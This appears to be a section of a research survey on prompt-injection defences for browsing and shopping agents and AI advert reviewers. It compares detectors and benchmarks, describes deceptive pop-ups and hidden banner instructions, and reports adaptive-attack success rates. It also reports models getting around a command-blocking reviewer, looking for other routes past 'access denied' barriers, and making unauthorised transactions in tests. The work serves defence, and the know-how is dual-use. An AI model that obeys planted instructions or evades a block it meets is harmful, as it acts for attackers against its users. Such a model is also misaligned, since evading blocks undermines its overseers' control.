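*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) found the same problem in detectors that other people had released. It compared 15 text detectors on three benchmarks, with each detector's threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, where it caught 95% of the injections. It caught 2% on AgentDojo, which simulates an assistant with access to email, banking and travel tools.

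Across all the detectors, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a Kendall correlation of 0.01 (identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0). One possible explanation is that PIGuard's published training data includes 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. Those inputs didn't include the specific attacks in the test, but they contained the same kinds of emails and tables that surrounded the attacks.

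False alarms were more consistent. A detector that wrongly flagged many harmless outputs on AgentDojo usually did the same on the third benchmark, which simulates customer service. False alarm rates ranged from zero to 93%. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, which would have blocked 69% of the tasks because a task usually needs several outputs. PIGuard scored a message confirming a password change as almost certainly an attack.

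The best detector, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82% of the injections on AgentDojo and all of them on the customer service benchmark, with almost no false alarms. Its developers trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu tested the detectors only on text, with fixed attacks, so the ranking doesn't show which detector would work best on adverts.

A single summary score can hide a high false alarm rate. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that detectors with good F1 scores still flagged harmless text about security, often with near certainty. Such text shares vocabulary with injections but contains no attempt to override instructions.

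### Current models as detectors

The general models in these comparisons are mostly old, but *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including several released in September 2026. Each model classified web pages using a standard detection prompt. The team includes staff at Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser. Most of the injections came from live pages that Perplexity's browser agent had read.

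The researchers paired each attacked page with a copy that lacked the injection but was otherwise the same. A detector therefore couldn't succeed by recognising the topic or design of attacked pages. The results below are for the HTML version, and the detection rates are calculated from the paper's accuracy and false alarm figures:

| Model | Attacked pages detected | Harmless copies flagged |
|---|---|---|
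| GPT-6 Astra | About 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | About 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 98% | 66.9% |

Newer models are better at this task, but even the best either miss a fair number of attacks or flag many harmless pages. The harmless copies may be harder to classify than ordinary pages because they come from the kinds of page where people plant injections. Three AI models decided which pages contained injections, so some labels may be wrong.

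The team tested only four smaller models on screenshots. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite detected about 83% of the attacked pages but also flagged 28% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.4 nano, which had done fairly well on HTML, detected only about a quarter of the attacked pages. Every injection in the benchmark had to be visible in the screenshot, so these results don't cover text that appears only in a page's code.

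The same study shows that a model can recognise an injection and still follow it, so asking a model whether a page is malicious doesn't reveal how it will act on that page. The researchers gave 15 of the models the attacked pages twice, once to classify and once as part of a user's task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page in the classification test. Claude Opus 5.5 both flagged and followed the injection on 16% of pages, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 1.6%. The scoring counted any partial compliance as following the injection, which was generous to the attacker.

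### Pop-ups that look harmless

All these tests measure whether a detector can recognise suspicious content. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues built AdaptiveVPI, a benchmark whose screenshots contain very little that looks suspicious. It has 360 page instances based on ten real websites, including Amazon, Walmart and the BBC. Each shows a pop-up with an ordinary request, such as to pass a security check, sign in again or allow notifications.

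The pop-up is dangerous because its button may lead to a fake sign-in page, a page that asks for permissions, or a file download. The button's address is in the page's code but not in the screenshot. A person could read everything in the pop-up, so only the destination of this deceptive request is hidden, much like that of the false close button in *AdInject*.

Half of the instances are for a screenshot agent (the researchers' "computer-use agent"). The other half are for a page-code agent (their "browser-use agent") that also receives a screenshot. Both agents run on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model.

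The benchmark measures how far each attack gets:

- Diversion means that the agent reaches the attacker's page.
- Engagement means that it interacts with that page, even if it only clicks on an empty area.
- Compromise means that it requests the file, types something into the sign-in form, or sends the permission.

Compromise can be more common than engagement because downloads count only towards compromise. A download starts with the first click and has no attacker's page to visit. Without a defence, the page-code agent completed the attack in 302 of 360 runs with a sign-in or permission page and in all 180 download runs. Its compromise rate was therefore 89.3% (482 of 540 runs), while its engagement rate was 84.7% of the 360 runs without a download.

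The separate measures also show at what point a defence stops an attack. With SnapGuard, the screenshot agent still reached the attacker's page in 77% of the relevant runs, but an alarm always stopped it before it interacted with the page. SnapGuard was too late to stop about 131 of the 180 downloads.

### Fixed and adaptive attackers

A fixed attacker uses the same pop-up whatever the defence. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and adjusts the attack to it. In this study, the adaptive attacker couldn't see the internals of the defence's model but had up to ten attempts per page, with feedback after each. The researchers then ran the chosen page three more times. The table gives the compromise rates:

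| Defence | Page-code agent, fixed | Page-code agent, adaptive | Screenshot agent, fixed | Screenshot agent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | Not tested | 92.0% | Not tested |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| WARD-2B | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Three prompt warnings | 89.4–93.7% | 94.8–97.4% | 96.5–98.7% | 98.7–99.3% |
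| Worked examples in the prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

SnapGuard looks like the best defence against the fixed pop-ups, but nearly all its alarms came from its texture test, which responded to how plain the page looked rather than to the request or the destination. Its protection therefore mostly disappeared against an attacker who knew about the test. The F1 score from its developers' own evaluation did not reflect this weakness.

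WARD-2B, the larger version of WARD, barely reduced how often agents were compromised, even when the pop-ups were fixed. WARD's developers had prepared it for attackers who rewrite their text, but the text in this test already resembled a normal notice. DeAction did better because it compares the proposed action with the user's task. It often blocked clicks on notification and browser-extension pop-ups because they had little to do with the task of finding a cheap television.

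A prompt warning is a passage in the agent's instructions that tells it to ignore pop-ups or refuse requests that conflict with the user's. Developers can add one without running a second model. None of the three warnings in the study reduced how often agents were compromised, and the screenshot agent did slightly worse with them. The agent may not have recognized a request to sign in as something the warning covered. In *AdInject*, a warning helped noticeably only when it named the false button.

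Worked examples were more useful for the screenshot agent. When the researchers put four examples of cautious reasoning in the prompt, including a refusal to enter a password, its compromise rate fell from 92.0% to 36.9%. The adaptive attacker brought it back up to 69.8%. The same examples did not help the page-code agent.

The defences did far better against older attacks that openly state what the attacker wants. The researchers tested the same agents on pop-ups from an earlier benchmark, VPI-Bench. Without a defence, the page-code agent tried to follow the instructions in 98.8% of runs and completed the attack in 35.1%. SnapGuard, both versions of WARD, and DeAction cut both figures to zero. For the screenshot agent, the compromise rate on the download pages fell from 82.7% to zero with WARD, 17.3% with SnapGuard and 32.7% with DeAction. A developer who tested only on those pages could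 reasonably have concluded that WARD had nearly solved the problem.

The rates depend heavily on the set-up. An 8-billion-parameter agent that signs in wherever a pop-up asks is an easy target, and a stronger agent might refuse without help. Pages that had worked on the Qwen agent also worked on two other open models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, in 84 to 95% of runs on average, but the study includes no large commercial model. The websites were screenshots used as backgrounds on local test pages, so an agent couldn't keep shopping behind the pop-up as it might on a real site. People could read all the pop-up text, so the results don't measure how well defences find faint text or computed pixel changes.

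Chen and colleagues provide some evidence from larger models. They tried injections from *BrowseSafe++* on seven agents, first unchanged and then with up to 64 attempts using feedback from the agent. The unchanged injections succeeded in 0.5 to 4.0% of 1,024 tasks. With the extra attempts, the rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79 to 95% for the other five.

They also added their own detector to one agent. It blocked 94.5% of the pages with unchanged injections, but adaptive attacks still succeeded in 84% of tasks, down from 94% without it. The test wasn't independent, but a team has little reason to exaggerate its own detector's failures.

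Whether an attacker could realistically make 64 attempts depends on their access. Someone with a copy of the agent can practise in private. An advertiser who submits a banner to a platform may learn only whether the platform accepted it, and could lose the account after repeated rejections.

### What protection costs on harmless pages

Zhang and colleagues also tested the defences on harmless pages. They ran each agent three times on an unaltered page and three times on a page with a cookie banner from each of the ten websites, for a total of 60 runs per agent. DeAction raised a false alarm in 5 of the 60 runs with the screenshot agent and 43 of the 60 (72%) with the page-code agent. Interruptions that frequent would make the page-code agent close to useless.

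Two changes probably made DeAction look worse than it would in normal use. The researchers replaced its original model with Qwen3-VL-8B, which may be worse at judging actions. They also ended a run at the first blocked action, whereas DeAction normally explains the problem and lets the agent try again. Based on its developers' figures, DeAction's false alarm rate with its best model was about 7% per action.

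None of the other detectors raised an alarm in these runs, but with only 20 different pages, this is weak evidence that their false alarm rates are low. If the three runs of each page always gave the same result, a detector that raises false alarms on 13% of pages in general would still have about a 6% chance of raising none on these 20.

The researchers then retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages, and the compromise rate fell to zero for both agents. To see what the detector had learned, they replaced the pop-ups' instructions with legitimate notices and removed the harmful destinations. The original WARD-2B flagged 1.1% of these harmless pop-ups, while the retrained version flagged 38.9% with the screenshot agent and 76.7% with the page-code agent. The retrained version also flagged more than 40% of harmless pop-ups from VPI-Bench, where the original had flagged none.

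The retrained detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. Pairing each attack with a harmless version in the training set, as WARD's original training did, might have prevented this. The reduction to zero is also less impressive than it sounds, because the starting rates of 91.5% and 87.0% are for the fixed pop-ups. The study doesn't report how the retrained detector performs against new adaptive attacks.

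### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

In most of these tests, a large share of the pages contain an attack, while almost none do on the open web. *PromptShield* (2025), which describes another detector, calls this the base rate problem. Because most inputs are harmless, the false alarm rate matters more than it does in a balanced test set.

Suppose an agent visits a million pages, of which 10 contain an injection. The detector finds 90% of the injections and wrongly flags 1.1% of harmless pages:

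true alarms = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.011 ≈ 11,000

About one alarm in 1,200 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one harmless page in 111,000.

The figures come from different settings, so the example can only illustrate the problem. The rate of 10 per million is roughly what Khodayari and colleagues found across all their sources combined. Common Crawl, which gives the fairest estimate, has about 8 per million. Their count is a lower bound, but it includes many injections in HTTP headers, which most agents never read. The pages an agent visits also aren't a random sample.

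The 1.1% is WARD-2B's false alarm rate on AdaptiveVPI's harmless pop-ups, and most pages have no such pop-up. On ordinary tasks, WARD's developers measured false alarms on about 0.26% of steps, which would still mean 2,600 per million steps. The 90% detection rate is an assumption, and it is too high for AdaptiveVPI's attacks, most of which WARD-2B missed.

How common attacks are changes the result more than any of this. With the same detector and a million pages:

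| Pages with an injection | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 11,000 | 0.08% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 10,989 | 7.6% |
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 10,450 | 81% |

An advertising platform could be further down this table than a shopping agent, because dishonest advertisers seek out such platforms. How much further is unknown, because no survey has measured the share of submitted adverts that contain hidden instructions.

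Perplexity's data suggest that false alarms are also common in practice. The classifier in its browser agent flagged roughly 603,000 pages over about a year. Chen and colleagues combined these with other pages that had matched suspicious phrases, then removed duplicates. A panel of three AI models confirmed injections on only 58,036 of the remaining 1.09 million or so pages, or 5.3%. Even if every confirmed page had come from the classifier, the panel would have confirmed only about one in ten of the classifier's alarms. The panel could have missed some real injections, and Perplexity may have set the classifier to flag anything doubtful.

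How much false alarms matter depends on how alarms are handled. If a person spends one minute checking each of the 11,000 alarms, finding the nine real injections takes about 183 hours, which a large platform might accept. False alarms are a bigger problem if an agent stops at every alarm. With a false alarm rate of 1.1% per page and independent errors, a shopping task that visits 20 harmless pages would have about a 20% chance of being interrupted unnecessarily.

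## What developers and advert platforms report about protection

Because detectors miss attacks and interrupt harmless tasks, developers also train their models to ignore planted instructions, and they limit what an agent can do without its user's approval. Some developers publish how often attacks still succeed, mostly in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models.

Developers vary widely in how much they publish. VentureBeat compared the documents available in June 2026. Anthropic had tested four kinds of agent against injections, while OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for one kind, tested with known attacks. VentureBeat listed no injection test from Google for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has since dropped the test it used for GPT-5.5 because recent models score close to the maximum. It now reports results over repeated attempts.

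### Published rates for Claude and GPT-6 Astra

The rates below come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and a post on browser agents that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5. The Opus 5 results are for the model with extended thinking, which has it reason before acting.

| Model and agent | Attempts | Did the attacker adapt? | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
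|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | 100 per environment | Yes | 8.0% of attempts | 1.4% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | 10 per scenario | Yes | 3.7% of attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, graphical computer use | 200 per scenario | Yes | 0.54% of attempts | 0.25% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 200 per scenario | To earlier models | 0.56% of attempts | 0.18% of attempts |
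| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | No | 2.0% chance of at least one success | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | No | Not given | 8.5% chance of at least one success |

Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models, has a benchmark that covers coding, tool use and computer use. It builds on a public competition, described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in which people searched for injections that worked on leading models. The benchmark reuses the attacks that succeeded against several of those models. Competitors could adapt their attacks, but the benchmark does not adjust them to the model being tested.

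Anthropic's zero for browser use comes from a test of 129 scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of what an agent meets, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. It also depends on auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. Without safeguards, the rates for other Claude models in the same test ranged from 0.93% for Sonnet 5 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 is more capable than Sonnet 5 but had a rate of 29.7%, so a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to hijack.

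The two Gray Swan results for Claude and GPT are not directly comparable because they come from different sets of attacks, 1,130 in Anthropic's card and 1,810 in OpenAI's. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, appears in both cards, with an attack success rate of 20.0% in Anthropic's and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so OpenAI's set was probably harder.

OpenAI also runs its own tests with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. Its indirect injections succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra, down from 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the success rates against the other two GPT-5.6 models were 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol was the weakest of the three in these tests but the strongest in the Gray Swan results published by Anthropic, where its rate was 20.0%, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

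This reversal may be because OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training. A model can learn to resist one attacker's methods without resisting others equally well, much as the detectors in Liu's comparison did well on the kinds of material they had trained on. The outside benchmark therefore deserves more weight.

The figures for Google's newest models also come from Gray Swan, which runs a public tracker and says it pays for the assessments itself. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, puts the chance of a successful attack across 15 attempts at 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst result, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that builds a shopping assistant on a weaker model can't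 assume it will resist attacks as well as Google's or Anthropic's models.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to injection than Opus 5. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results on every injection test, but also that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic has since replaced its top models too, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November.

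### Images and the attacker's goal

These results don't show how well the models resist instructions in images. In Anthropic's browser test, the agent encounters the attacks through screenshots or by reading the page, and the card combines the results for both. OpenAI's headline figure from Gray Swan combines coding, tool use and computer use. The Astra card has a separate test with images, but it measures how the model responds to harmful requests from the user, which is closer to a jailbreak.

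Tests of graphical computer use are the nearest substitute, because the agent works from a picture of the screen. Some models have been much weaker in these tests. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, but the first attempt on a graphical system succeeded 17.8% of the time. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that most of Claude Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness on the Gray Swan benchmark was in graphical computer use. Opus 5's coding and graphical rates in the table are almost the same.

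When an agent that uses a graphical interface follows a planted command, the command wasn't necessarily hidden. It could have been in an ordinary, readable email. To tell the two cases apart, a developer could plant the same command in readable type, in faint type and in the page code, and report the failure rate for each.

Gray Swan's scenarios also involve irreversible harm, such as stolen or destroyed data, a compromised system or an unintended payment. A model could resist nearly all of these attacks and still follow the headphone banner's mild instruction to rank a product higher in a list.

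### How a low rate grows over repeated attempts

The estimate for repeated viewings of a banner used the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which assumes that all n attempts are independent and have the same chance p. Developers' results make it possible to check this against measured rates:

| Model and test | One attempt | Later, by the formula | Later, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 38% after 10 | 33.6% |
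| The same | 4.7% | 99% after 100 | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 38% after 15 | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical computer use | 17.8% | Almost 100% after 200 | 78.6% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula works fairly well for ten attempts but much worse for a hundred.

When Claude Opus 5 was tested on graphical computer use without safeguards, 0.54% of 2,800 attack attempts succeeded, or about 15. All the successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, so 200 attempts were enough in only 7% of scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed about 66% of the time.

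Within the one weak scenario, about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. An attacker there would have a chance of about 79% after only 20 attempts, if those attempts were independent. In the other 13 scenarios, 200 attempts achieved nothing. The average of 0.54% therefore describes neither situation. A better estimate uses a separate rate pₛ for each scenario:

chance after n attempts = average over all scenarios of [1 − (1 − pₛ)ⁿ]

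The rates for Opus 4.6 fit the same pattern. The 78.6% after 200 attempts and the 57.1% with safeguards on match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. If Anthropic calculated them that way, the safeguards fully protected three of the 11 vulnerable scenarios and left eight open to an attacker who keeps trying.

If shopping is one of a model's weak spots, the headphone advertiser's banner could work on a large share of shoppers who use that model. Otherwise, showing the same banner again will achieve little. The formula can also give too low a figure, because an attacker who learns from failed attempts may improve each time.

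### Training a model to disregard instructions in content

OpenAI describes its method as adversarial training. An automated attacker called GPT-Red plants instructions in material that the model reads during a task, and the model learns to resist them while still completing the task. Without that second requirement, the model could resist every injection by refusing to read any web page, which would make it useless. OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, so the attacker also improved with practice.

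Training can work without producing an alarm, unlike a detector. A model may read the grey line without obeying it and carry on comparing headphones. But it is hard to decide what the model should learn to ignore, because an agent has to follow some instructions on web pages, such as "enter your postcode to see delivery times", to complete the user's task.

Developers can help models resist hidden instructions by marking untrusted material and training the model to treat it as information rather than instructions. The role markers that Ye and colleagues studied serve this purpose, but not reliably.

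Marking content as untrusted works less well for pictures. Software can mark a whole screenshot, but the agent still has to act on the checkout button in it. Marking only an advert within the screenshot would require the page code, because the image doesn't record which pixels belong to the advertiser.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Anthropic considers injections especially dangerous when an agent can both read private data and take actions for the user, since an attacker can then have the agent send the data out. A developer can reduce the damage by giving an agent only one of these abilities. For example, an agent that compares headphones doesn't need to open the user's email, and one that reads email may not need to visit unknown websites.

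Auto mode limits actions more flexibly. Anthropic uses software it calls probes to check incoming material for injected instructions, and a separate classifier to block outgoing actions that look dangerous. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both. If each layer missed 10% of attacks, 1% would get past both if the misses were independent, but 10% would if both layers missed the same attacks. A mild request to recommend certain headphones could easily evade both, because the request looks like sales copy and the resulting action looks like an ordinary purchase.

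Software should enforce these limits, because an agent may look for a way around them. OpenAI tested how its models respond when Auto-review, a second model that checks certain commands in its coding tool, blocks an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did. In a separate test with barriers such as "access denied" messages, Sol looked for another route in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Neither test included a planted injection, so the results show how the models behave when simply carrying out a task.

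### Asking the user first

Approval works at a later stage, just before a purchase or a transfer of data. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask. It tested the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, without policy | Astra, with policy |
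|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped Sol a great deal. Astra was already more careful, and the policy reduced its unauthorised transactions but not its data leaks. OpenAI designed these tests to be difficult, so the rates don't apply to normal use. The tests also measure mistakes of judgement more than resistance to injections.

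The policy is text that the model has to follow. A hidden instruction could claim that the user has already approved a purchase, and the model might then not ask. A payment system that charges the card only after the user presses a button doesn't rely on the model to judge whether the user has approved.

A confirmation button protects the user only if they can see what they are approving. The user learns less from a request to "continue with the order" than from one that lists the product, seller, price and delivery address. Before the agent shares data, the user needs to see what it will send and to whom. Frequent requests also lead people to approve without reading, so they are best saved for serious actions.

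### If the hidden instruction goes undetected

Suppose that no detector flags the grey line on the banner. How much the other measures help depends on what the line asks for:

| Measure | Sending private data | Buying something unrequested | Favouring the advertised headphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and marking | Help if the model gives the line no authority | Help if the model gives the line no authority | May help, but published tests concentrate on more serious harm |
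| Limited permissions | Prevent it if the agent can't reach the data or send it | Prevent it if the agent can't pay | No help |
| Approval enforced by software | Helps if the user sees the data and recipient | Helps if the user checks the order | Little help, because the order looks normal |

Limiting an agent's permissions and requiring approval for its actions protect most reliably against theft, because these measures don't depend on anyone recognising the injection. They do little to prevent slanted recommendations.

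A shopping agent could avoid part of this problem by removing advert slots from the page before the model sees it. That would get rid of the grey line without anyone having to find it. It wouldn't help when a merchant puts the same line in a product photograph, which the agent may need to see.

### OpenAI's statement that injection may never be fully solved

In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. David C reached a similar view that month, and Anthropic wrote in its post on browser agents that the problem was far from solved.

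OpenAI's later documents report large improvements without claiming a solution. The August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 card put indirect attacks at about 3 to 4%, and the September card calls Astra the company's most robust model so far. It also says Astra "saturated" the test of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, with a score of 99.99%. A saturated test can no longer distinguish between good models. Anthropic retired an older Gray Swan benchmark for the same reason, and its models still failed some attacks in the replacement.

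Astra's 8.5% over 15 attempts, with safeguards on, is consistent with the December statement. The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 goes further than Anthropic's evidence, which covers one product in its safest configuration. Lower attack rates help, but developers still need to limit what a hijacked agent can do.

### What the tests leave open about advert platforms

All the published rates above are for agents that work for a user, not models that approve adverts. They don't show how well advert platforms protect their AI reviewers, or whether the platforms screen adverts for text aimed at AI systems. Google and Meta both develop models and sell advertising, but a good score for Gemini wouldn't show how well Google's AI advert reviewers are protected, because that also depends on the reviewer's instructions, the size at which it receives images, and whether it opens the page the advert links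 to.

A platform could test its own reviewer with the matched pairs suggested for detectors, and publish how often the hidden instruction changed the decision. The test would need to include adverts that break the platform's rules, like the one for military glasses, because an instruction to approve an acceptable advert would not change the decision.

The protections for shopping agents don't transfer easily to AI agents that review adverts. A reviewer may need no access to private data or payments, but the attacker only wants an approval, which is the reviewer's normal output. The nearest equivalent to asking the user is to have people recheck some approved adverts. If a platform rechecked a random 2% of approvals, an advertiser who got 50 forbidden adverts past the AI reviewer would have about a 64% chance of facing at least one human check. This assumes that each advert is selected independently,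 which is reasonable because the platform chooses at random and the advertiser can't influence the choice.

A human reviewer could reject an advert for a fraudulent product without noticing the hidden text. The headphone banner would probably pass, because its visible content is an honest offer and the grey line is as hard for a reviewer to see as it is for a shopper.
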